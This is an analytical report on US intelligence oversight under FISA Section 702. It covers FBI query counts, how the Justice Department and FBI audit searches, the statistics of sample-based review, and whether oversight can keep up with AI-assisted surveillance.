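# Whether human oversight of intelligence agencies can keep pace with automated surveillance

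## Who checks intelligence agencies and how

Intelligence oversight means checking that secret services obey the law and use their powers for the purposes the law allows. Democracies usually divide this work among several oversight bodies, which are institutions outside an agency's chain of command that review its conduct. They include courts, inspectors, expert commissions and legislative committees. The American arrangements date largely from the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had long spied on people in the United States because of their political views. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to hear surveillance applications.

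Agencies now use software to collect, sort, search and increasingly interpret communications, while their overseers still rely largely on people reading records. The danger is nominal oversight, meaning review that exists in form but could not detect serious misuse, or could not correct it. The best public evidence on whether this is happening comes from one US programme.

### Section 702 and its lapse

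Under the original FISA, the government had to show the court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications outside FISA and sought the court's approval only after the programme became public in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court insisted in May 2007 on judging each target itself, the administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law that August. Section 702 replaced it in 2008.

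Section 702 allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without an individual warrant. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications that set out the kinds of intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans' information. Four certifications are in use, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The court reviews the rules and the agencies' record of following them, but the agencies choose the targets, an estimated 349,823 in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect messages that Americans send to targets. Officials can later search for an American's messages in this data without a warrant, and most of the political dispute is about those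 searches.

The statute lapsed on 12 June 2026. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR that both chambers of Congress had made a series of failed attempts to extend it. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Democratic support had collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily.

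Collection under Section 702 continues despite its repeal because a transition rule keeps every order and directive in force until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026. Until that approval expires on 17 March 2027, the court keeps its supervisory authority and can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply with its orders. After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target again.

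Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics are holding out for major reforms, especially a warrant requirement. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the anoni.net community's account of 4 December, lists no renewal and treats the defence bill as an open question.

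### One email, from collection to report

Suppose an engineer in Ohio writes to a colleague in Istanbul. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has targeted the colleague because it expects to learn about missile parts.

Collection starts with that choice of target. Analysts must have reason to believe that the colleague is a foreigner, is abroad and is likely to have intelligence of an approved kind. The provider must then hand over the colleague's mail, which includes the engineer's message but not the rest of the engineer's mailbox. Software can help decide whom to target. According to a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, AI-assisted targeting could greatly increase the number of targets, and so the number of Americans' messages in the database. An overseer can check the reasons on file for each target. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated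 Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), gives targeting compliance rates for 2021 to 2024 of at least 99.82% for the NSA and 99.96% for the FBI. Those rates come from the government's own assessments, and they measure whether targets fit the rules, so they could stay just as high if the number of targets doubled.

The stored email is raw data, meaning that nobody has yet reviewed it or removed protected personal information. Software labels, filters and eventually deletes it. Staff at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can access raw data, depending on the certification. The FBI can access only what relates to its national security investigations, about 3% of targets in 2025. At this stage an overseer could check who has access, whether the filters work and whether old data is actually deleted. Such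 checks are uncommon, at least in Europe. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019), a study for a Berlin think tank, found that agencies rarely submit their filters to independent tests, and that data can be kept past its legal limit when staff merge sources with different retention periods.

The next stage is search. A query uses one or more terms, such as a name or an email address, to retrieve raw data already collected. If the FBI searches for the Ohio engineer's address, that is a U.S.-person query, one whose term identifies an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation. Under the rules, a query must have a foreign intelligence purpose and a specific factual basis for expecting a result, and it must be worded so that it does not pull in material needlessly. Reviewers can later check all three against the query log, which records who searched for what,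 when and why, and gives them more evidence than they have at any other stage.

It is hard to know from outside how far software has changed this stage. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, treats the agencies' tools as ordinary information retrieval at something like the scale of the internet, with the details hidden by pages of redaction. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how an AI model could go further by continuously scanning the whole database for certain sentiments or attributes and flagging the matches, with no officer typing a name. ARI does not show that any agency does this, and the software is secret. Whether such a scan would even count as a query is a separate legal question.

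The next stage is analysis, in which someone reads the email and combines it with other material. According to *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, a 2024 briefing by DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security services, software now does some work that analysts used to do, including transcription and face matching. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that current AI can go much further and assemble scattered data into an intimate portrait of one person's politics, religion, health and sex life. An overseer can ask an analyst what led to a conclusion, but if a model ranked or summarised the material first, the overseer also needs to know what the model left out, which the analyst may not know.

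The last stage is the report. Before circulating it, the agency has to remove the engineer's identity unless readers need it to understand the intelligence or the information is evidence of a crime. These reports reach the top of government. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information from the NSA. A finished report is easy to review because it is short and written for people, but it doesn't show whom else the software examined before the report was written.

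Across the five stages, most written justifications are for decisions an official has to make, such as whom to target, what to search for or whether to name an American. Much of the newer software runs between those decisions.

### The overseers

Six kinds of institution can look at some part of this process. The table shows their American versions.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
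|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance staff (FBI) | Query logs and systems, from inside | Training, corrections, discipline | A U.S.-person query, when a supervisor or lawyer refuses approval |
| Justice ministry (Department of Justice) | Every FBI U.S.-person query, after the event | Explanations, legal compliance | The yearly certification, if the Attorney General will not sign |
| Court (FISC) | Certifications, rules, compliance records | Amended rules, further reports | The whole programme, by withholding approval |
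| Inspector general | The department's records and staff | Answers to its recommendations | Nothing directly |
| Expert commission (PCLOB) | Briefings and classified files | Information, declassification on request | Nothing directly |
| Legislature (congressional committees) | Classified briefings, some court hearings | Testimony, new reporting duties | The legal authority, by repeal or lapse |

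Internal compliance staff are closest to the work, but they answer to the agency's own chief, so they are not an oversight body in the strict sense. The Justice Department is also in an odd position because it audits the use of certifications that the Attorney General co-signs. In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt published by the Miller Center, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks points out that government lawyers matter more in national security than elsewhere because courts and outside lawsuits have less influence on what the government does.

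The court has often made the government amend its rules or report on compliance. In each yearly review, it must now also hear from an amicus curiae, an outside lawyer who can argue against the government's position. But the court learns about the agencies' conduct mainly from the executive branch, a weakness that other overseers share. PCLOB staff concluded in April 2026 that recent reforms of FBI searching appear to be working, and noted that the court and the Justice Department's inspector general had reached similar views in 2025. The inspector general's conclusion rested on oversight reports by the Justice Department and the FBI. The agreement among these institutions is some evidence that the reforms are working, but their conclusions are not wholly independent, and an error in the underlying audits could affect all of them. The April report also lacked the authority of the board itself,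 which did not have the quorum to vote on it.

Legislatures can change the law, but they often learn little about particular operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares legislative bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and finds that at most one could lawfully receive notice of a new deployment of autonomous cyber weapons within 72 hours. The statutes that give these bodies privileged access to secrets often also deny them information about current operations. India's defence committee has no comparable right to classified briefings.

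Even the strongest legislative tool, letting a surveillance power expire, works slowly. Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, but collection can continue for nine months after that. Six days before the expiry, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided legislative oversight into two types. In "police patrol" oversight, overseers look for violations themselves, by inspecting files or auditing a sample of decisions. "Fire alarm" oversight lets other people raise complaints, which the overseers then respond to. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of work and mostly turn up nothing, while alarms take legislators little work until someone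 complains.

The argument fits ordinary regulation better than it fits surveillance. A company that loses a licence knows it and can complain, but the Ohio engineer will probably never learn that anyone read the email. Alarms about secret programmes therefore have to come from the few people who can see inside, usually employees, and sometimes from journalists they talk to. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who disclosed much about Section 702, is the obvious example. Patrols therefore matter more here than they do elsewhere, but they are not always well maintained. The US Government Accountability Office's *DOD Intelligence* (2024) found that the Defense Department's intelligence oversight office had switched from inspecting individual agencies to assessing high-risk areas across the department.

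Automation affects patrol and alarm oversight differently. Patrols have far more to cover, but automation also tends to leave machine-readable records, which an overseer with the right software could check faster than a person could read files. Alarms depend on someone seeing something wrong and objecting to it. When a program takes over analysts' work, fewer people are in a position to do that, even if patrols become faster.

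Malik and colleagues propose a combined approach in which a dated notice to the legislature triggers questioning of the staff who approved a deployment. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea in classified settings.

### What keeping pace would mean

Whether oversight "keeps pace" is really several questions, and a body can do well on one while failing another. Four tests separate them.

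Volume is a problem for oversight if reviewers can't examine enough of an agency's activity to find serious misuse. Whether they can depends on how many searches there are, how many people check them, and whether the misuse leaves a record.

A reviewer who finds a breach two years late may still establish what happened, but by then the agency has had two years' use of the data. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves rules for up to a year at a time, but an agency can change its software many times in that period.

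The test most specific to AI is whether a reviewer can understand what a system did, and why, well enough to judge whether it was lawful. Reading every log entry does not help much if the entries record only that a model produced a score.

The last test is the power to correct, meaning that an overseer's findings change what the agency does. Better technology helps least with this test. The Defense Department's oversight office recommended hundreds of improvements between 2017 and 2022, but the GAO found that the office had not monitored whether the department carried them all out. Correction can also fail when a statute grants a power in very broad terms, because an overseer who may check only for legality will find little to object to, even with good access.

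### The two positions

Deeks, the best-known pessimist, describes national security decisions as a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Classification already hides these decisions from outsiders, and agencies are now adding AI systems whose workings even their users and programmers generally cannot follow. She argues that this will make it harder for Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers to check the executive, and that officials will not fully understand their own decisions. Her concern is mostly that people will not understand how the systems work. She still sees some use in the existing checks, and wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI by statute, on the model of the law on covert action. She also looks to allies and technology companies for extra pressure.

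Vieth and Wetzling hold the optimistic view, but they start from a similar complaint, that growing volumes of data already overwhelm the legal safeguards. They quote an official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency: "Either we adapt to start using new techniques, or we become irrelevant." They think the same is true of overseers. They propose seven tools, including software that looks for suspicious patterns in query logs and a monitor that checks whether agencies delete data when they should. They expect these tools to improve oversight at lower cost, and to add to traditional inspection rather than replace it.

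The evidence for that expectation was thin in 2019. Some oversight bodies already used a few of the tools, and other tools came from financial supervision and IT security, but Vieth and Wetzling judged what looked feasible mainly from interviews and a workshop with practitioners. Many of the tools also need direct access to an agency's live systems, which software cannot secure by itself and only a minority of European oversight bodies had.

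## How many searches are made and how many people review them

In the year to November 2021, the FBI ran roughly three million U.S.-person queries of Section 702 data. In the year to November 2025, it ran 7,413. The Justice Department (DOJ) would have needed hundreds of lawyers to read all the 2021 queries, whereas a handful could read the 2025 queries. Reviewers can therefore keep up with the FBI's searches much more easily than in 2021, almost entirely because the FBI searches less.

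### Counting the FBI's searches

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the counts each spring. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The earlier counts and most of the dates of the rule changes come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered.

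| Year to November | FBI U.S.-person queries | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Searches still included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Very large batch searches early in the year; from summer, staff had to opt in to Section 702 data, and lawyers had to approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of opt-in searching |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New disciplinary procedure; lawyers had to approve every batch |
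| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers had to approve every U.S.-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year of the 2024 rules |

These figures count distinct search terms. The FBI counts one query if five agents search for the same email address during the year, and five if one agent searches for a single person's name, passport number and three email addresses. The totals are therefore not the number of Americans searched for or the number of searches run. The year runs from December to November because the FISC ordered the FBI to report quarterly on that cycle.

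Batch searches raise the FBI's count of U.S.-person queries. An FBI tool runs many terms at once when they share a justification, and if any term relates to an American, the FBI counts them all as U.S.-person queries. ODNI gives the example of a batch with one American and 49 foreigners, which adds 50 to the total.

Another figure for 2021, 3.4 million, includes repeated searches for the same term. The FBI began removing duplicates for the report covering 2022, and without them the 2021 total is 2,964,643. PCLOB gives 3,171,012 queries for the first half of 2021 and 223,041 for the second. These add up to the higher figure, so they evidently include the repeats.

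The first half of 2021 was also unusual. According to PCLOB, almost all the queries in that period came from several large batches that one user ran while looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber operation against critical infrastructure. The 2020 figure is therefore probably a better baseline for normal practice before the reforms, and the 2025 count is still 99% lower than that.

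### The other agencies and the foreign targets

The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 7,724 U.S.-person search terms in 2025. The total rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, and most of that increase came from the NSA. ODNI does not split the 2025 total by agency. The NSA counts each term its lawyers approve, even if nobody uses it, while the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center count the terms they used.

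The NSA also searches metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, separately from the content of messages. It counts each of these searches, including repeats, so 15 searches for one phone number count as 15. It reported 8,328 in 2025, up from 6,444 the year before.

The number of foreign targets is much larger, with 47 in 2025 for every U.S.-person term the FBI searched for. It rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, an increase of 30% in two years. It has gone up every year except 2020 since ODNI began publishing it. The Justice Department reviews each of the NSA's targeting decisions afterward, so this part of its work has grown while its review of FBI searches has shrunk.

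### How the 2024 law made full review possible

Before 2024, the Justice Department's National Security Division checked a sample of the FBI's searches and inferred the rest. It usually visited twenty to thirty field offices and reviewed queries from a short period at each. In 2023 the FISC welcomed signs of improvement but noted that the division could examine only a fraction of the queries, so it might still have missed serious violations.

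The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 replaced this with human review of every recorded U.S.-person query. Four rules together made that practical, two of which were older than the law.

Opt-in searching cut the numbers more than any other rule. FBI staff often search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 the software included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI had designed it that way so that nobody would miss a threat, but many employees searched Section 702 data without knowing it. After the Justice Department made the FBI reverse the default, the half-yearly count fell by 93%. The end of the Russian batches and the new approval rule for large batches account for part of that fall, so the 93% overstates the effect of the new default. In April 2022, though, the FISC compared two three-month periods and found that the new default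 was the "only apparent explanation" for the drop between them.

Requiring written reasons did less to reduce the number of searches than to speed up their review. The FBI began asking for a justification in 2019, but at first it let users pick one from a menu, and the FISC doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts. From late 2021, users had to write the reason themselves before they could see the results. Some found ways to open the results without writing anything, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search. Searches for foreigners need no written reason. To review them, auditors often have to ask employees about searches they ran weeks or months earlier, and the employees may not remember why they ran them, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

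The requirement for prior approval of every U.S.-person query began in 2024. The law lets a supervisor or a lawyer approve a query, with an exception for threats to life, but the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to do so. Searches for politicians, political organisations and journalists need the personal approval of the FBI's Deputy Director, and witnesses said some requests waited weeks or months. The law's sensitive categories also include religious figures. The FBI ran 227 searches in these categories in 2024 and 839 in 2025.

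The FBI keeps no record of the requests that its Deputy Director turns down, so it is hard to tell how strict the Deputy Director's approval is. One witness remembered "two or three" refusals by Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended recording refusals as well as approvals. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the office answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The office's position is more convincing, because an auditor who sees only approvals can't distinguish a careful approver from one who signs everything.

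The fourth rule was a legal requirement that the Justice Department audit, within 180 days, every query the FBI labelled as a U.S.-person query. The department's National Security Division worked faster, starting each week on the previous week's queries. It used logs sent by the FBI because it has no direct access to the FBI's search systems, and it emailed the user or the user's office lawyer when a log was unclear. In the first year after the law passed, it reviewed about 9,089 queries. This figure is higher than the published annual counts partly because it includes repeated searches.

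Congress set the audit requirement to expire no later than 20 April 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the division keep reviewing every U.S.-person query whether or not Congress renewed the requirement.

To review all searches about Americans, the division also had to reassign auditors from other reviews. It still reviews searches that the FBI labels as foreign, but only by sampling. In the year after the law passed, it examined a random sample of 498 of them from across the FBI, and another 10,667 at eighteen field offices and one FBI headquarters division. It planned to visit the four largest offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, but later said that it might revise this plan if staff were short. If the FBI wrongly labels a search about an American as foreign, the full review misses it, and the division checks it only if it falls in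 a sample.

### A staffing sum

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each query and has 1,600 hours a year for the work, reviewing the 2,964,643 queries made in 2021 would take about 494,000 hours, or 309 full-time reviewers. The queries made in 2022 would need about 12 reviewers, and those made in 2023 about 6. Reviewing the 7,413 queries made in 2025 would take 1,236 hours, which is less than one reviewer's year.

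The ten-minute figure is a guess, and the real time must vary a lot. Checking a familiar kind of search against its approval form may take two minutes, while a doubtful one can require several emails and a legal discussion. If the average is an hour, reviewing the 9,089 queries that the National Security Division reviewed in the first year would take about six people. Even at one minute per query, reviewing the 2021 total would take 31. So the present volume is easy to review on any reasonable assumption, while reviewing the 2021 volume would have been expensive at best and possibly impossible.

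The 2021 figure may overstate the work of review because it includes the Russian batches. One employee ran most of those queries for one reason, so a reviewer might have dealt with thousands of them by reading a single justification. The FBI's guidance does not quite allow this, since each term in a batch has to meet the legal standard on its own, but a sensible auditor would probably not have spent ten minutes on every name. A fairer baseline may be the second half of 2021, which had 223,041 queries. At that pace, and at ten minutes per query, the work would need 46 full-time reviewers, which is a large but plausible number.

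The same calculation gives a heavier workload for foreign targets. If the Justice Department spent ten minutes on each of the 349,823 targets of 2025, it would need about 36 reviewers. At one minute each, it would need fewer than four. This is only a rough guide, because one target may use several phone numbers or accounts that each need a separate decision, and some targets carry over from earlier years without a new decision. Still, it suggests that the FBI's searches, which get most of the political attention, are now the smaller part of the reviewing. The targeting compliance rates of over 99% also mean much more if a lawyer spent ten minutes on each decision than if a lawyer glanced at it.

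### The people who do the auditing

The FBI also audits itself. In 2020, after years of improper searches and an inspector general's report criticising other FISA applications, Attorney General William Barr authorised a new Office of Internal Auditing. Led by an assistant director, the office was to audit the FBI's national security work routinely. From April 2024 it also reviewed every U.S.-person query, in parallel with the National Security Division.

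The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the auditing unit had three FBI employees and three contractors. One employee was the unit's chief and another managed its information technology, which left a supervisory auditor and the three contractors to do most of the auditing. More than a dozen positions were vacant. Some had candidates, but a government-wide hiring freeze began in January 2025, before the candidates had cleared their background checks. The contract for the three contractors was due to end in 2026, which would halve the unit.

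In March 2025 staff learned that the office would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the following month. The Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation when the inspector general reported, and the inspector general could not yet judge its effect. Staff said that their mission had not changed.

If they did nothing else, four auditors working 1,600 hours each could spend about 42 minutes on each of the 9,089 queries. At the 2022 volume they would have had about three minutes per query, and at the 2021 volume about eight seconds. But they had a lot of other work, since the office was running four other audits of the FBI's FISA work at the time of the review. The unit had finished five of the ten audits it had started since 2020.

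Before the 2024 law, the office reviewed small samples of searches. Its first audit of searches examined 2,159 made between April 2020 and March 2021, when the FBI was running hundreds of thousands of U.S.-person queries a year. Its second audit examined 558 searches.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agreed with witnesses that the reviews by the National Security Division and the FBI's auditors were largely duplicates. It recommended that the division keep the full review while the auditors turned to areas it did not cover. The division is independent of the FBI, must report violations to the FISC, and already reviews the corresponding searches at the other agencies. Its lawyers also said that the FBI's auditors did not yet know the law well enough to take over. The auditors had no lawyers of their own and consulted the FBI's legal department when a case was unclear.

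The recommendation makes sense as a use of scarce staff, although the two reviews were never completely separate. The FBI's auditors collected approval forms and explanations and passed them on, and the division's lawyers checked the auditors' worksheet before contacting an employee to avoid repeating questions. If the FBI's auditors stop covering every query, the division will have to collect more of this material itself. The inspector general's report doesn't give the number of reviewers in the division, so outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity they have.

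### Searches that nobody runs

FBI and Justice Department officials worry that the number of searches has fallen too far. They gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General three explanations. Employees have to write a justification and fill in a long form before they can search for an American. They then face questions from two sets of auditors, which witnesses called "audit fatigue". They also fear punishment for an honest mistake, and some call the consequences "FISA jail". Many searches find nothing, so an employee may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble. If one of those skipped searches would have revealed a plot, the reforms will have done harm that compliance figures don't measure.

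The evidence for this is weak so far. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why the number fell, and the witnesses were mostly repeating what they had heard from colleagues. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. Since June 2023, one medium-sized field office has gone further than the law by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. People there said the lawyers could cope and agents liked having the "top cover", meaning proof that someone had approved the search.

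The fear of punishment also looks out of proportion to the punishments. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 matters under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of suspected reckless or deliberate misconduct. But employees can lose access to FISA data while a case is open, and some cases stayed open for months, so even someone who had only mistyped a name might have had reason to worry. The FBI has since introduced a faster procedure for typing errors.

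These explanations also account less well for the 96% fall between 2021 and 2022, which came before the disciplinary procedure existed and before most searches needed approval. Many of the searches that disappeared then were ones employees had never meant to run on Section 702 data. Officials' concerns fit the later falls better, especially the drop from 57,094 search terms to 5,518 in a year, after approval became compulsory. Some of the lost search terms may well have been useful.

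PCLOB takes the concern seriously and adds that employees may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. The Justice Department reported this anecdotally and called it potentially very inefficient. If the practice is common, it would also weaken oversight, because someone who reads through a foreign target's mailbox may see more of an American's messages than a narrow search would show, and would not have to write down a reason for looking.

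### What happens without an audit duty

No law requires anyone to check every FBI assessment, a preliminary inquiry that the FBI can open without specific facts pointing to a crime or threat, as long as it has an authorised purpose and a clear objective. During an assessment, agents may search public records, use informants and follow people in public. According to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024. About 14% of those in the category that includes most checks on possible crimes and threats became investigations.

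The FBI relies on its staff to report when they break the rules for assessments, and it told the GAO that this probably misses some violations. It had not looked into whether other tools could find them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about once every four years. The FBI does not share what it learns at one office with the others, even though offices make similar mistakes. It accepted all three of the GAO's recommendations.

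The FBI's searches of Section 702 data got two audits each because the FISC kept finding violations and Congress made a full audit a condition of renewing the law. Assessments are less intrusive, and nobody with comparable power insisted on reviewing them all. The number of cases does not explain the difference. The FBI closed about 18,000 assessments a year, so two people could look at all of them if each took ten minutes. An assessment file takes longer to read than a line in a query log, but even at an hour each, the job would need only about eleven people.

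### Whether oversight grew or the workload shrank

Full review became possible mostly because the number of searches fell. The National Security Division reassigned auditors it already had, and the FBI's audit unit stayed short of staff, so neither could have reviewed the 2021 volume in full. Fewer searches still means fewer intrusions on the privacy of Americans whose messages are in the database. But full review depends on the number staying low, and several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI's auditors could not keep up with both full review and their other audits, particularly if the number rose again.

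Prior approval limits how quickly the number of searches can rise. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to approve a search, approving as many as the FBI made in 2021 would require 309 lawyers. If the FBI built a tool that searched for millions of Americans, it would need a way to approve searches in bulk to follow the approval rule.

Batches are the one part of the approval system in which the number of searches can grow much faster than the number of decisions a lawyer has to make, because a lawyer can approve many terms together. The FBI ran 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. It told PCLOB that it had not studied the reason for the increase, but suggested that users had become more familiar with the rules, that operations had increased, and that prosecutors needed more searches for material they must disclose to defendants. Disclosure searches for Americans rose from 113 to 1,081.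 None of this suggests abuse, and a few thousand queries are still easy to audit, but tens of thousands of improper queries between 2019 and 2021 came from batches.

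## What reviewing a sample can and cannot detect

Reviewing a sample of searches is a good way to measure how often staff make ordinary mistakes, but a poor way to catch someone who misuses the system once, and it becomes worse at catching them as the number of searches grows. The Justice Department used this method for the FBI's searches about Americans until April 2024 and still uses it for searches labelled as foreign.

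### The arithmetic of a random sample

Suppose reviewers check a random fraction f of all searches, k of which are violations. Each violation has a 1 − f chance of going unchecked. The chance that all k go unchecked is about (1 − f)^k, so the chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of searches checked | 1 violation | 10 violations | 50 violations | 300 violations |
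|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An employee who looks up a former partner once will almost certainly escape a 1% sample. If the employee does it every week for a year, reviewers have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the searches. An operation with 300 improper searches has a 5% chance of escaping the sample entirely, although reviewers who see just one or two of them may take them for isolated mistakes.

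A sample can contain no violations even when the full set of queries contains thousands. Under the statistical "rule of three," if n randomly chosen queries contain no violations, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. This is because the chance of drawing n clean queries at a true violation rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of 3,000 queries therefore leaves room for a violation rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the 2,964,643 U.S.-person queries that the FBI ran in 2021 would include about 2,965 violations, though the real number could be zero.

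The precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many searches reviewers check, and hardly at all on the total. A sample of 3,000 would measure the error rate about equally well for the 2021 searches and for the 119,383 searches of 2022. But the chance of catching one particular search depends on the fraction that reviewers check, which would be 0.1% for 2021 and 2.5% for 2022. So if an agency's searches grew 25-fold and its sample stayed the same size, it could report an equally precise compliance rate while its reviewers became 25 times less likely to see any given abuse.

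### How often the FBI's searches broke the rules

The next table shows the share of searches that failed the legal standard for queries. The figures come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

| Review | Searches checked | Share failing the standard |
|---|---|---|
| FBI audit, searches from April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 18% |
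| FBI audit, searches from July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 4% |
| Justice Department reviews of 17 FBI divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | 19,364 | 0.9% |
| Full review of U.S.-person queries, results reported by mid-March 2025 | 4,732 | 0.66% |
| Full review of U.S.-person queries, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 0.75% |

The FBI's two audits also covered searches of data from individual FISA orders, so they are not strictly comparable with the later rows, but the fall from 18% to 4% is much too large to be chance. The Justice Department's own reviews also improved, from a failure rate of 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. A few hundred searches are enough to measure rates this high, but low rates are harder to measure. In a random sample of 498 searches labelled as foreign, the department found four violations of any kind, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2%.

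Reviewers can miss even common mistakes for years. The Justice Department found no significant problems with the FBI's searches in the first several years after 2008 and began to see more violations only around 2016. In November 2020 the FISC concluded that the FBI's failure to apply the standard was "more pervasive than was previously believed". The problem may have grown, or the early reviewers may have missed it. Those reviewers had little evidence to check, because the FBI did not record its reasons for searches until 2019.

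Reviewers can also miss a problem because mistakes cluster in particular offices. The 0.9% in the table is 171 failures in 19,364 searches. One division ran 2% of the searches (396) but had 27% of the failures (46), a failure rate of 11.6%. The rate for the other divisions is 0.66%, the same as in the full review, where 31 of 4,732 searches failed. The two reviews covered different searches, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that sampling gave a fair picture of the usual error rate. Sampling is less reliable for finding an office with an unusually high failure rate. If reviewers visit half the offices in a year, they have an even chance of missing a problem confined to one of them, however many searches they read elsewhere.

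The 11.6% may also be less alarming than it looks. The inspector general reported that one employee ran 43 improper searches to find spam and mark it as reviewed. If that employee worked in one of the 17 divisions, it must have been this one, because no other had so many failures. The FISC has since approved rules that allow such searches. A compliance rate is a poor measure of harm because it counts an improper search for spam the same as an improper search for a senator.

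In the full review, 127 of the 9,089 queries broke some rule, and 68 of those failed the legal standard. In 37 of the 68, the employee had mistyped a search term, and in 13 the search was broader than the one a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis, mostly because the FBI could not connect the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power. Most of the other violations were searches without a lawyer's approval, and nearly half of these came in the first two months of the new rule. A 1% sample would have contained about 91 queries, with an even chance of including none of the 68 that failed the legal standard and an 83% chance of including none of the 18 that lacked a sufficient factual basis.

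### Choosing what to check

Reviewers are more likely to find improper searches if they divide the searches into groups and check more of those in the riskier groups, which statisticians call stratified selection. Since 2024 the Justice Department has reviewed every batch search, every search in a sensitive category and every search made only to find evidence of a crime.

Suppose reviewers have time to read 1% of the 119,383 queries made in 2022, or 1,194, and that 500 of the queries concern politicians or journalists, five of them improper. A simple random sample has a 5% chance of including at least one of those five. If the reviewers instead read all 500 and spread the remaining 694 checks over everything else, they will see all five. But they will check fewer of the other queries, so if those include fifty violations, the chance of catching at least one falls from 39% to 25%. This is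 usually worthwhile, because a query about an opposition candidate can do far more damage than a mistyped phone number.

The person running the search usually decides which group it belongs to, which weakens this method. In the year after the 2024 law, an FBI employee noted on an approval form that seven searches concerned the media and needed the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyer who approved the form did not remind the employee to get the Deputy Director's approval, and the employee ran the searches without it. The employee also did not mark them as sensitive in the system. The Justice Department caught this because it was reading every U.S.-person query. A 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the seven.

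Employees sometimes mislabel searches deliberately. One employee labelled a search for an American as foreign to see the results without having to write a reason. The only employee the FBI referred for a misconduct investigation had labelled searches about journalists as not sensitive, and the investigators had to establish whether this was intentional.

In the samples it took after the 2024 law, the Justice Department found that 0.6% of the searches labelled as foreign were about Americans, and so had not received the full review. One employee who had relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 errors. At that rate, about 600 of every 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would be about Americans. The labels were much less accurate in 2021, when the department found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches, over 90% of which were about Americans but labelled as foreign.

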